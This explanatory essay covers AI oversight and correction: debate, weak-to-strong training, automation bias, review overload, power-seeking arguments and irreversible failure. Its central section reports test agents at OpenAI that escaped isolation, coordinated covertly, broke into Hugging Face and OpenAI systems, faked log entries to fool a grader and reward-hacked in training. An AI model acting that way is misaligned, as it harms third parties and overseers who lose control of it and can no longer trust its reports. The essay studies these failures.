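Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods that let people, often with help from AI, judge work they could not do or fully check alone. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) gives two reasons for wanting such methods. Having people evaluate a system's behaviour often is expensive, and some outputs, such as complex code or the summary of a whole book, are hard for anyone to evaluate.

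One method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge decides between them. The judge only needs to follow the argument, and training rewards each debater for exposing the other's mistakes. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

Early experiments were encouraging. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues asked people questions about stories they were not allowed to read. These judges chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time after a debate between two people who had read the story, and 74 per cent of the time after talking to a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, up from 60 per cent without help.

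In those experiments, the debaters had information that the judge lacked, and they could settle a dispute by quoting the story. A great mathematician debating a good one can't always settle a dispute by quoting a text. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser. But when the debaters had no hidden text to quote, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

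Another method trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels, some of which are wrong. The hope is that the strong model already knows a good deal about the task and learns from the labels what the supervisor wants, without copying all of its mistakes. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI measured success as

share of the gap recovered = (result with weak labels − weak supervisor's result) ÷ (result with correct labels − weak supervisor's result)

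Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a weaker supervisor, a model about as capable as GPT-2, which was released four years earlier. They compared the supervisor's score with the score GPT-4 gets when trained on correct labels, and measured how much of that gap GPT-4 recovered using the supervisor's labels. For example, if the supervisor scored 60 per cent, and GPT-4 scored 80 with the supervisor's labels and 90 with correct ones, it would have recovered two-thirds of the gap. GPT-4 did nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks when the researchers used a technique that let it stick to its own confident answers. It recovered much less of the gap when predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The researchers could calculate these results only because they had the correct answers, which nobody would have for work beyond human ability.

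### When the gap in ability widens

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how well oversight works as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer. They had language models play four games. In Debate, a weaker model judges the debaters. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret enemy. In Backdoor Code, one model plants a hidden fault in a program and another looks for it. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates.

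The researchers rated the players on the Elo scale, which comes from chess:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))

The gap is the opponent's rating in the game minus the overseer's. If the ratings are equal, the overseer wins half the time, and if the opponent is 400 points ahead, the overseer wins one game in 11. For general ability, the researchers used ratings from a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. A 400-point lead in general ability does not always mean the same lead in a particular game, because some games favour the overseer.

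They then considered *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees one that is stronger still. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If the top system is 400 points stronger than the first overseer and the game favours neither side, a single step succeeds 9 per cent of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 24 per cent of the time, but both succeed only 6 per cent of the time. If the game instead gives the overseer a 400-point advantage, one step succeeds half the time and two steps succeed 58 per cent of the time. Extra steps therefore help only if the game favours the overseer enough.

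From the results of the games, Engels and colleagues calculated how often the best chain would succeed with a general gap of 400 points:

| Game | Success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7 per cent |
| Mafia | 13.5 per cent |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0 per cent |
| Wargames | 9.4 per cent |

The rates fall further with larger gaps. Even in Debate, oversight would fail nearly half the time. It worked best there because stronger judges were better at finding the truth, but stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, stronger models gained more as attackers than as inspectors, mainly because more of their planted faults worked, though the working faults were no harder to spot.

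The percentages come from curves fitted to simple games, so they are a poor guide to the exact odds in real life. The planted faults were often obvious to people, and pretending to escape in a story is very different from doing it. The Debate result also assumes that the two debaters really oppose each other. But the general pattern is likely to hold: a weaker overseer can oversee a stronger system, and how much stronger the system can be depends heavily on the task.

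### Automation bias

People who oversee machines are prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when there is good reason to doubt it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms to rate, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

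People trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. Those who saw sound advice from a chatbot scored about 85 per cent on diagnostic cases, while those who saw advice with deliberate errors in some cases scored about 73 per cent.

Looking things up may not help either. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports experiments in which people judged answers from an AI system that they knew was usually but not always right. After researching a question online, they became more confident in the system's answer even when it was wrong. Showing them arguments for both answers helped when the system was wrong, but no method tested gave an overall advantage. The paper also reanalyses earlier, more hopeful experiments and concludes that the human judges probably did well partly because they knew things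 the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

In the experiments that Vaccaro analysed, people made the opposite mistake of overruling an AI system that was right. Both mistakes arise because people can't tell which answers to doubt. Better AI may make this harder to fix. If a system is right 99 times in 100, a reviewer who approves everything will also be right 99 times in 100, and will look diligent until a wrong answer they approved does serious damage.

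### More work than reviewers can read

A person who can check one piece of work in ten minutes may not have time to check 10,000. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the *oversight gap* as the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. AI can widen this gap by producing more work to check, or narrow it by helping with the review.

The best evidence on volume comes from a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of its developers and 196,212 *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before the company adopts them. By April 2026 the average developer was submitting 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025. The changes had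 also become larger, so developers had not met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

The company's number of changes roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share with a written comment from a person also fell, from about 39 to 21 per cent.

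There were so many more changes that people still commented on about two-thirds more of them than before. But the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that supervising AI will become a growing share of people's jobs. At this company, the typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved twice as many without comment as before.

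The code did not obviously get worse. Developers reversed no larger a share of changes than before, and bug fixes were no more likely than new features to follow a change written by AI. The AI reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, or the human reviews may never have caught much. Any damage may also take longer to appear, since these measures miss security holes and code that is hard to maintain. The researchers regard their findings as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and they note that the company, which put no limit on the use of AI tools, was an unusually favourable place for such an experiment.

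Open-source projects show a similar decline in human attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI research software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. People reviewed a smaller share of changes as signs of automation increased. Changes that bore traces of AI were less likely to get a human review, typically by about eight percentage points, but this difference disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. The number of review comments per line also fell on code without such traces. Reviewers seem to be short of time in general rather than neglecting AI's work in particular.

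Code written by AI takes more effort to review than code written by people. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI's code needed 11.8 per cent more rounds of review.

### Fourteen seconds in May 2010

Hiring more reviewers lets a company check more work, but it doesn't help the reviewers notice a problem faster. This limit affected stock markets in the flash crash of 6 May 2010. That afternoon an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on an American share index. The program sold in proportion to recent trading volume and ignored the price. Automated traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This increased trading volume, so the program sold faster.

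In one 14-second period, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. At one point the Dow Jones index of leading shares was more than 9 per cent below the previous day's close, and much of that fall happened within minutes. Some shares in large companies sold for a cent.

Nobody could have worked out in 14 seconds what was happening, and regulators published their explanation nearly five months later. As Wiener had feared, people learned too late when to turn the machines off. The futures price stopped falling because the exchange's computers automatically paused trading for five seconds.

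People still had a part in it, because they had chosen in advance what should trigger a pause, though they could choose badly. American markets had a rule that stopped all share trading after a fall of 10 per cent, but it did not take effect that day. Regulators later lowered the threshold to 7 per cent and introduced limits for individual shares. The new market-wide rule halted trading on four days in March 2020.

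Halting trading works because an exchange can measure prices continuously and stop all trading from one place, and a pause doesn't do much harm. Exchanges can also undo some of the damage, as they did when they cancelled more than 20,000 of that afternoon's trades. An aircraft can't pause in mid-air, and AI agents that work across many companies' computers can't all be stopped from one place.

### Which tasks stay checkable

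The table assumes that reviewers have enough time and pay attention.

| Task | What people can check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring a number | The whole answer | Almost nothing |
| Formal proof | Every step, by computer | Whether the statement is the intended one |
| Software | Its behaviour on chosen tests | Faults that no test covers |
| Short-term forecasts | Accuracy over many questions | Skill at predicting rare or distant events |
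| Economic policy and strategy | Arithmetic and sources | Whether another plan would have done better |
| Long-run safety | Known kinds of failure | Failures nobody has thought of |

Some tasks in the table can become easier to check. De Moura told Superinteressante that proving a program free of bugs used to cost ten times as much as writing it, so firms did it only for critical software such as cryptography. AI is making such proofs much cheaper. He says the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had planned to spend five years putting the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and that AI did it in 11 days. Banks and power companies may soon be able to demand proofs for software they can now only test, though someone will still have to specify what the software should do.

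Nobody has found a similar way to check policy or strategy, which also affects how developers train AI for such work. They can train a model to write proofs by rewarding only those that pass the kernel, so its proofs need not become less trustworthy as it gets better at mathematics. For a 20-year economic plan, the quickest reward available is readers' approval, which a model can get by making the plan look good.

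## What changes when the hazard pursues goals?

A model that is rewarded for making a plan look good responds to the people who check it. Lead, by contrast, settles in the same places whether or not anyone measures it, so Patterson's methods kept working year after year. But some older hazards also respond to countermeasures, and societies have long experience with them.

### Beetles, smugglers and AI agents

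Insects adapt to pesticides without foresight. Farmers on Long Island, New York, began using DDT against the Colorado potato beetle in 1945, and it was failing by 1952. They adopted dieldrin in 1954, and it had failed by 1957. Carbaryl lasted from 1959 to 1963. The species has since become resistant to more than 50 compounds.

Resistance spreads because the spray kills the competition. Suppose one beetle in a million happens to carry a protective gene and passes it on, and the spray kills 95 per cent of the others in each generation. Then

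resistant beetles per ordinary beetle after n generations = 0.000001 × 20ⁿ

After four generations about 14 per cent of the beetles are resistant, and after five about 76 per cent are. The farmer sees the spray work almost perfectly and then suddenly hardly work.

People can counter this process because insects can't plan. In 1996 American farmers began to grow cotton that makes its own insecticide, and regulators required them to plant some ordinary cotton as well. Susceptible insects survive on the ordinary plants and breed with the few resistant insects, which slows the spread of resistance. In Arizona the pink bollworm, a moth whose caterpillars eat cotton, stayed susceptible for more than a decade. In India few farmers planted the ordinary cotton, and resistance was widespread within about ten years.

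A smuggler is harder for customs officers to catch than a beetle, because he can find out how they search and prepare for it. Volkswagen's engineers prepared for emissions tests in the same way. People have long had to contain hazards that have foresight, but until now the foresight has always been human.

Current AI agents can adapt both through training and during a task. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, including tricks nobody wanted, much as spraying pesticide favours resistant beetles. During a task, an agent can also predict a check and prepare for it, though its predictions may be poor.

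### From a goal to a reason to resist

Many researchers who hold the exception view expect foresight to be dangerous whatever the AI system is trying to do. Stephen Omohundro set out a version of their argument in 2008, and Nick Bostrom developed it:

1. A system with a goal chooses actions that help to achieve it.
2. Most goals are easier to achieve with more money, computing power, information and freedom to act.
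3. Most goals go unmet if somebody switches the system off or changes its goal.
4. A capable system therefore has a reason to keep its options open and to prevent people from stopping it, almost whatever its goal is.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. Even without a survival instinct, the robot can work out that it won't be able to fetch the coffee if it is switched off.

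If an AI system's goal were picked at random, it would probably give the system a reason to stay switched on. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, one that follows if people switch the system off and nine that remain within reach if it stays on. A goal that ranks the ten at random puts the switched-off outcome first only one time in ten. But developers don't choose goals at random. They can reward a model for stopping when someone tells it to, so training may produce goals quite unlike the average possible goal.

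Russell himself helped to work out an exception. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues consider a robot that wants what a person wants but is unsure what that is. Let u be the value of its plan to the person:

value of acting at once = average of u

value of letting the person decide = average of (u if u is positive, otherwise 0)

Suppose the robot's plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person knows whether the plan is good and would stop a bad one, letting them decide is worth 6 on average. The robot therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch.

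That reason disappears if the robot is certain that its plan is good, and it weakens when people judge badly. If the person decides by tossing a coin, deferring is worth only 1, which is less than acting at once. When overseers can't check a system's work, their decisions are closer to a coin toss, so poor oversight could weaken a system's reason to accept oversight.

Other premises are disputed too. The first step assumes a goal that persists from one situation to the next, but a language model may have no goal that outlasts its current task. A system's reason to resist may also be weak, since resistance has drawbacks and might fail. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that resources and continued operation can become useful to a system as a means to other ends. They add that this depends on the system and its constraints, and does not imply that every capable AI will seek power or resist intervention.

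### The gorilla comparison

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell compares humanity's prospects with those of gorillas. Gorillas and people descend from common ancestors that lived millions of years ago. People are weaker than gorillas but more intelligent, and the survival of gorillas now depends on what people decide. Russell uses the term *gorilla problem* for the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are.

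The Roots of Progress' *Four lenses on AI risks* suggests that people in such a relationship might live like pets, more comfortably than they could manage alone but without control. At worst, the machines might exploit them like livestock, exterminate them like pests or drive them extinct through neglect. The essay treats the relationship as an extreme case of the *principal–agent problem*, which arises whenever somebody acts on another's behalf but has their own interests. Rules are only a partial remedy, because some agents learn to avoid getting caught instead of learning to follow them.

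The comparison with gorillas shows that greater intelligence can lead to control over another species without any hostility towards it. It is weak evidence about how likely this is with AI, because AI developers design their systems, test them and decide which tools they can use, while gorillas had no such advantage over people. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power depends on this advantage. But it is limited by how well developers understand what they have built.

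### Systems that have to earn access

*Misalignment* means that an AI system acts against the intent of its developer or user. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Because power would help it do this, it takes control of the world's resources and uses up those that people need to survive.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that organisations don't adopt technology in a way that would let this happen. Suppose someone tells a robot to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it takes the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system has to behave sensibly in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones, so one that lacks common sense would fail early.

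A more worrying system would behave well until it had enough power to behave badly. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers have an advantage over ordinary victims of deceit because they can examine the inside of a model. AI also helps them detect deception, and defences elsewhere, such as secure power grids, can limit the damage if detection fails.

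They concede that one training method, rewarding a system for a single measure of success over a long period, is notorious for producing misalignment. For example, a program that played a boat-racing game learned to circle and hit the same targets for points instead of finishing the course. They expect such agents to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in the real world.

Narayanan and Kapoor also class catastrophic misalignment as a *speculative risk*, meaning one that may turn out to be zero. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid, YR4, about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or not, and further measurements settled the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor think research could likewise show whether the assumptions behind the paperclip story hold for real systems. They contrast such risks with nuclear war, whose probability reflects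 how unpredictable events are.

The AI Futures Project rejects the distinction. Forecasters can't agree on the risk of nuclear war either. On Metaculus, a quarter put the chance of one before 2050 below 16 per cent and another quarter put it above 40 per cent. The group also recalls early March 2020, when some people dismissed the forecast of a COVID-19 pandemic because it rested on unproven assumptions. It accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of treating uncertainty about a danger as a reason to act as if there were none. The accusation goes too far, because Narayanan and Kapoor want stronger defences against misuse and expect these to help against misaligned AI too. But nobody has yet measured the abilities of the misaligned AI that those defences would have to work against.

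### The limits of ordinary security

The AI Futures Project argues that ordinary computer security works only because most attackers have limited skill and patience. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides all threats into Mossad (the Israeli intelligence service) and everyone else. A good password stops everyone else, but no password will protect your data if Mossad wants it.

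The group identifies three assumptions behind ordinary security. The defender knows for certain that some parties, such as a spam filter, are friendly. Attackers spend less on any one target than a state could. A hacker who escapes arrest still doesn't overturn the laws that protect the victim. The group thinks a hostile superintelligence would make all three assumptions false, so the group would rather make sure that the AI is not hostile in the first place.

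Intelligence services catch one another's spies, so even a highly skilled opponent can lose. The comparison also assumes a superintelligence, which nobody has built. But the assumption about friendly parties can fail much sooner, as OpenAI found in the summer of 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July 2026 OpenAI began running tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called the flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet. But many of them found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

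Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had written. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

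The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. After Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, agents turned to OpenAI's own research network and gained full control of part of it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, and linked it to the break-in the next day. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

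As far as anyone can tell from their written reasoning, the agents were trying to pass the test. Most had already worked out the right flag by cheating. But they had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. They hoped to find out at Hugging Face how the grader worked. Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the grader and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' attempts. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify these motives and did not have time to check the results carefully.

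The agents showed foresight by predicting a countermeasure and spending days trying to defeat it, but they were wrong, because OpenAI's grader made no such check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) points out that their efforts could not have improved their scores.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that the attack was out of bounds, and some questioned whether it was ethical. Over 90 per cent of the agents that had been on the message board for some hours joined in anyway. Earlier accounts had made the agents sound more innocent. In late July Fortune (2026) wrote that the models may not have considered their work cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He may well have been right that they intended no damage.

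A few agents refused. Others set limits, such as one that decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. OpenAI describes another that hesitated because it had no permission to attack an outside company. When a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the hesitant agent treated this as authorisation.

This behaviour fits parts of the argument about goals. Of the 100 agents, 66 showed a broader interest in acquiring shared access or credentials, as the second step predicts. The agents' treatment of their own survival fits less well. Several risked or ended their own runs to gather information for the rest, and one reasoned that its own chance of success was probably gone, so sacrificing itself was rational. This doesn't refute the argument, because an agent that values its survival only as a means to a goal has no reason to preserve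 itself once that goal is out of reach. But it does show that such agents won't always try to survive. The agents also readily took up one another's projects, which counts against the premise of a fixed goal, though an agent that adopts any goal it reads on a message board is still a concern.

### The case for an ordinary accident

OpenAI ran the test without the protections it uses for its public products. When it later added the instructions and software that its ChatGPT models normally run with, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI already had a system that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not applied it to this test. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

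The test was also badly designed for agents that seldom give up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Many were probably impossible, because agents could not get the flag by using the specified weakness.

People missed several warnings too, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the same kind of activity, but those on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired it, unknowingly cleared the message board and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders who handled the repair did not realise what the agents had been doing.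 A warning was lost in much the same way before the Three Mile Island accident.

Other industries have also run tests with the safety systems off, and the remedies are familiar: better isolation, more monitoring, and clear rules about who can stop a test. Narayanan and Kapoor could add that the research model failed early, as they said a misaligned system would. OpenAI restricted access to it and never released it.

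### The case for a new kind of hazard

Chernobyl also began with a badly run test, but OpenAI's agents, unlike the reactor, looked for a way around their operators. No person told them to attack Hugging Face. They found weaknesses that neither company knew about, divided up the work, and changed plans when one approach failed. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents together achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone.

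After OpenAI wiped the first message board on 6 July, agents built another within two days by a different method. The research model had gone through part of its training while the earlier board existed. Over one training run that contributed to the model, OpenAI found increasing rates of forbidden communication and of searching for hidden files and grading code. One agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software found a way to copy the original and earned a high reward. This resembles pesticide resistance more than a plot, because training had favoured the habit of looking for a way round, and blocking one route left that habit intact.

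Even the hundredfold reduction is less reassuring for a large group of agents than for a single one. If 20,000 agents work independently and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way in, at least one will almost certainly succeed. If each agent's chance is a hundred times lower, the chance that at least one succeeds is still about 18 per cent. That agent can then pass its discovery to all the others. In July one agent posted the stolen credentials on the message board, and hundreds of agents joined the attack the next day.

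Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about earning access assumes that people decide what a system can reach. OpenAI had given these agents almost no access, and they took the rest without permission. They gained no marks, so they were as ineffective as the essay predicts, but they were still dangerous. Failures in early testing protect the public only if the test site can contain them.

The evidence on whether AI helps defenders is mixed. Monitoring would probably have caught the attack, but it relies on written reasoning, which is harder to monitor in OpenAI's next model. The agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their actions. At least 96 of about 1,300 records contained faked entries. These all appear to have been small experiments, and in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents said they wanted to fool the automatic grader rather than people.

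Wijk and colleagues could not have read the records in time without AI, so they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack, did most of the analysis. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators did not notice it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

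## Can mistakes with AI still be corrected after they happen?

The remedies for the attack on Hugging Face came after the harm, as most did with lead, CFCs and nuclear reactors. Fixing problems afterwards is tolerable as long as the harm leaves people able to fix them.

### The case for trial and error

On 1 April 1979, four days after the accident at Three Mile Island began, the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1979) wrote *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the magazine *American Scientist*. He had recently published an article called "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All", and the accident seemed to refute it. He replied with an argument about how things become safe:

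1. New technologies go wrong in ways that nobody foresaw.
2. People find most of these faults by using the technology.
3. A rule against any trial that might go wrong therefore prevents the learning that makes later versions safer.
4. Such a rule leaves society with its old dangers and with fewer resources for coping with unexpected ones.

He wrote that the steam engine would never have survived such a rule. He also thought it extremely expensive to prove in advance that no harm will occur, because somebody can always think of another possibility to rule out. He compared the demand to the warning "your first mistake will be your last", which a crook gives his accomplice in a parody of a 1930s gangster film.

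Wildavsky contrasted resilience with *anticipation*, the attempt to prevent harm before it occurs. He wanted to balance the two by taking precautions against the most likely or most dangerous harms and keeping the capacity to deal with the rest as they came. In energy, resilience meant having several sources of power, so that a country could give up one that turned out badly. He wrote that he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the industry. By the same reasoning, he might have worried about an economy that ran on two or three AI models.

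In his later book *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky preferred anticipation only where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it, as Short (1990) explains in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*. Neither is true of advanced AI, so his rule seems to favour resilience. AEI, a think tank in Washington, draws that conclusion and calls open-source AI a cornerstone of safety, because a system whose parts never face risks cannot adapt to new ones.

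But Wildavsky, one of the best-known defenders of trial and error, made an exception for irreversible harm. In *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), he and Weiner considered a society that seemed so precarious that the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe. Such a society, they wrote, would have to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover". People who cite Wildavsky on AI therefore still have to show that AI falls outside his exception.

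Short also objected that Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across society but said little about who suffers the harm. The factory workers whom DBCP made sterile, for example, had not volunteered for a trial. Short added that people discover many hazards only because governments monitor public health. Leaded petrol was an enormous trial, but people learned little from it while hardly anyone outside the industry was measuring lead.

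### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why correction often comes late. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes this difficulty to the people and institutions that have adapted to the technology, some of whom have an interest in keeping it.

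Better forecasts would help only with the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, the difficulty of foreseeing a technology's effects. Collingridge favoured decisions that a society can easily reverse, so that mistakes made in ignorance do less damage. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* reconsiders his work in light of current demands that innovators be responsible and accountable.

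By Collingridge's standard, AI is both easier and harder to correct than older technologies. A company can switch off a model on its own servers in minutes, whereas refiners needed years to remove lead from petrol. But nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights. Customers can also become attached to a model quickly. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but users protested so strongly that the company restored the model for paying customers within days.

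### A failure that nobody survives

Collingridge feared that late correction would be expensive. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares fear that it will be impossible. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, and their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Their argument about correction runs as follows:

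1. Developers can safely test their methods only on AI systems that are too weak to overpower humanity.
2. The same methods must later work on a system that is strong enough.
3. The two situations differ in a way that matters, because only the stronger system has a real opportunity to take over.
4. If the methods fail on the stronger system, nobody will be left to improve them.

Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that failure on the "first really dangerous try" is fatal. A comment on the forum post *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* contrasts failures that people can learn from with failure that "kills the observer", and adds that the difference remains even if progress from one to the other is gradual.

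Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the third step with a colleague called Bob. To find out whether Bob would abuse his power as dictator of your country, you first make him the pretend dictator of your town. He behaves well, but the townspeople could have beaten him up if he hadn't, so you have learned little about what he would do with an army. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes get things right the first time. The designers of a space probe can't fully reproduce on the ground the conditions it will face, but they can rely on well-tested theories. Nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI system's behaviour will change as it becomes more capable.

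Critics reply that a new situation may not differ from the old one in a way that matters. A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia. That is true of machines whose behaviour doesn't depend on where they are, but some language models can already detect when someone is testing them, which makes the comparison with Bob more apt.

A better objection is that nobody will give an AI system absolute power straight out of the laboratory. It will first do the work of an intern, then of a senior employee, and perhaps then manage other AI systems. A system with hostile aims would have to hide them perfectly at every stage, while still making mistakes in its other work. So people would probably see increasingly serious failures before the fatal one. The *Non-review* itself adds that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss accidents in reactors and spacecraft but leave out the reactors that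 worked and the spacecraft that returned safely. It finds nothing in our experience with AI so far to suggest a single threshold beyond which recovery is impossible.

Gradual deployment makes warnings likely, but they help only if developers remove the cause of the misbehaviour. A company that needs its product may instead train away the misbehaviour it can see, leave whatever is hardest to detect, and then do the same with a more capable model. OpenAI's staff had warnings before the attack on Hugging Face and carried on testing.

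Other critics accept that AI is dangerous but doubt that catastrophe is nearly certain. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* calls an AI takeover plausible but rejects the claim that it is more than 98 per cent likely. A review published by Lawfare, an American site on law and security, identifies three questions the book leaves open: how hard it is to give AI the right aims, whether an AI system with the wrong aims would defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. These are good reasons to doubt the book's title. But the case against relying on trial and error holds even if the probability is far below 98 per cent, as simple arithmetic shows.

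### Twenty failures: an invented illustration

Suppose that people need to experience 20 serious failures before they learn to make AI safe, and that each failure has a probability q of being irreversible. If the failures are independent,

chance of getting through all 20 = (1 − q)²⁰

| q | Chance of getting through |
|---|---|
| 0.01 per cent | 99.8 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 98 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 82 per cent |
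| 10 per cent | 12 per cent |

If q is 0.01 per cent, trial and error is a reasonable way to make AI safe. If q is 1 per cent, trial and error is slightly more dangerous than one round of Russian roulette, with everyone's life at stake. Experience would hardly help people tell which value was correct, because the first five failures would very probably be survivable in either case.

The formula also shows why anticipation and resilience can have the same effect. If q is 1 per cent, better theory that cut the number of failures from 20 to five would raise the chance of getting through from 82 to 95 per cent. Stronger defences that cut q to 0.25 per cent, with 20 failures as before, would also raise it to 95 per cent.

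Nobody knows the value of q. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that a well-founded probability comes either from a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or from an exact model, as in poker. Neither exists for AI catastrophe. Even if people had already survived 20 relevant failures, the kind of calculation that Kalra and Paddock used for cars would show only that q is probably below about 14 per cent. As with past technologies, anyone alive to check the record would find no such catastrophe in it, whatever the value of q.

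Experts' estimates don't settle the matter either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who put it at 10 to 25 per cent. In the illustration, an overall risk of 10 per cent would correspond to a q of about 0.5 per cent. But these estimates are personal judgements, which Narayanan and Kapoor note often differ by orders of magnitude.

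The failures may not be independent or equally dangerous. To put Yudkowsky and Soares's argument in numbers, suppose that q is 0.01 per cent for the first 19 failures and 20 per cent for the last, because by then the systems are far more capable. The chance of getting through all 20 is about 80 per cent, and the record would look excellent until the last one. But people might also learn something from each failure that makes the next one less dangerous, so q could fall.

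Several systems can also fail from the same cause, as Short noted of the backup systems Wildavsky favoured. If an electricity company used one AI model to run its grid, watch for faults and plan repairs, a single flaw in the model could disable all three.

### Whether to act on a speculative risk

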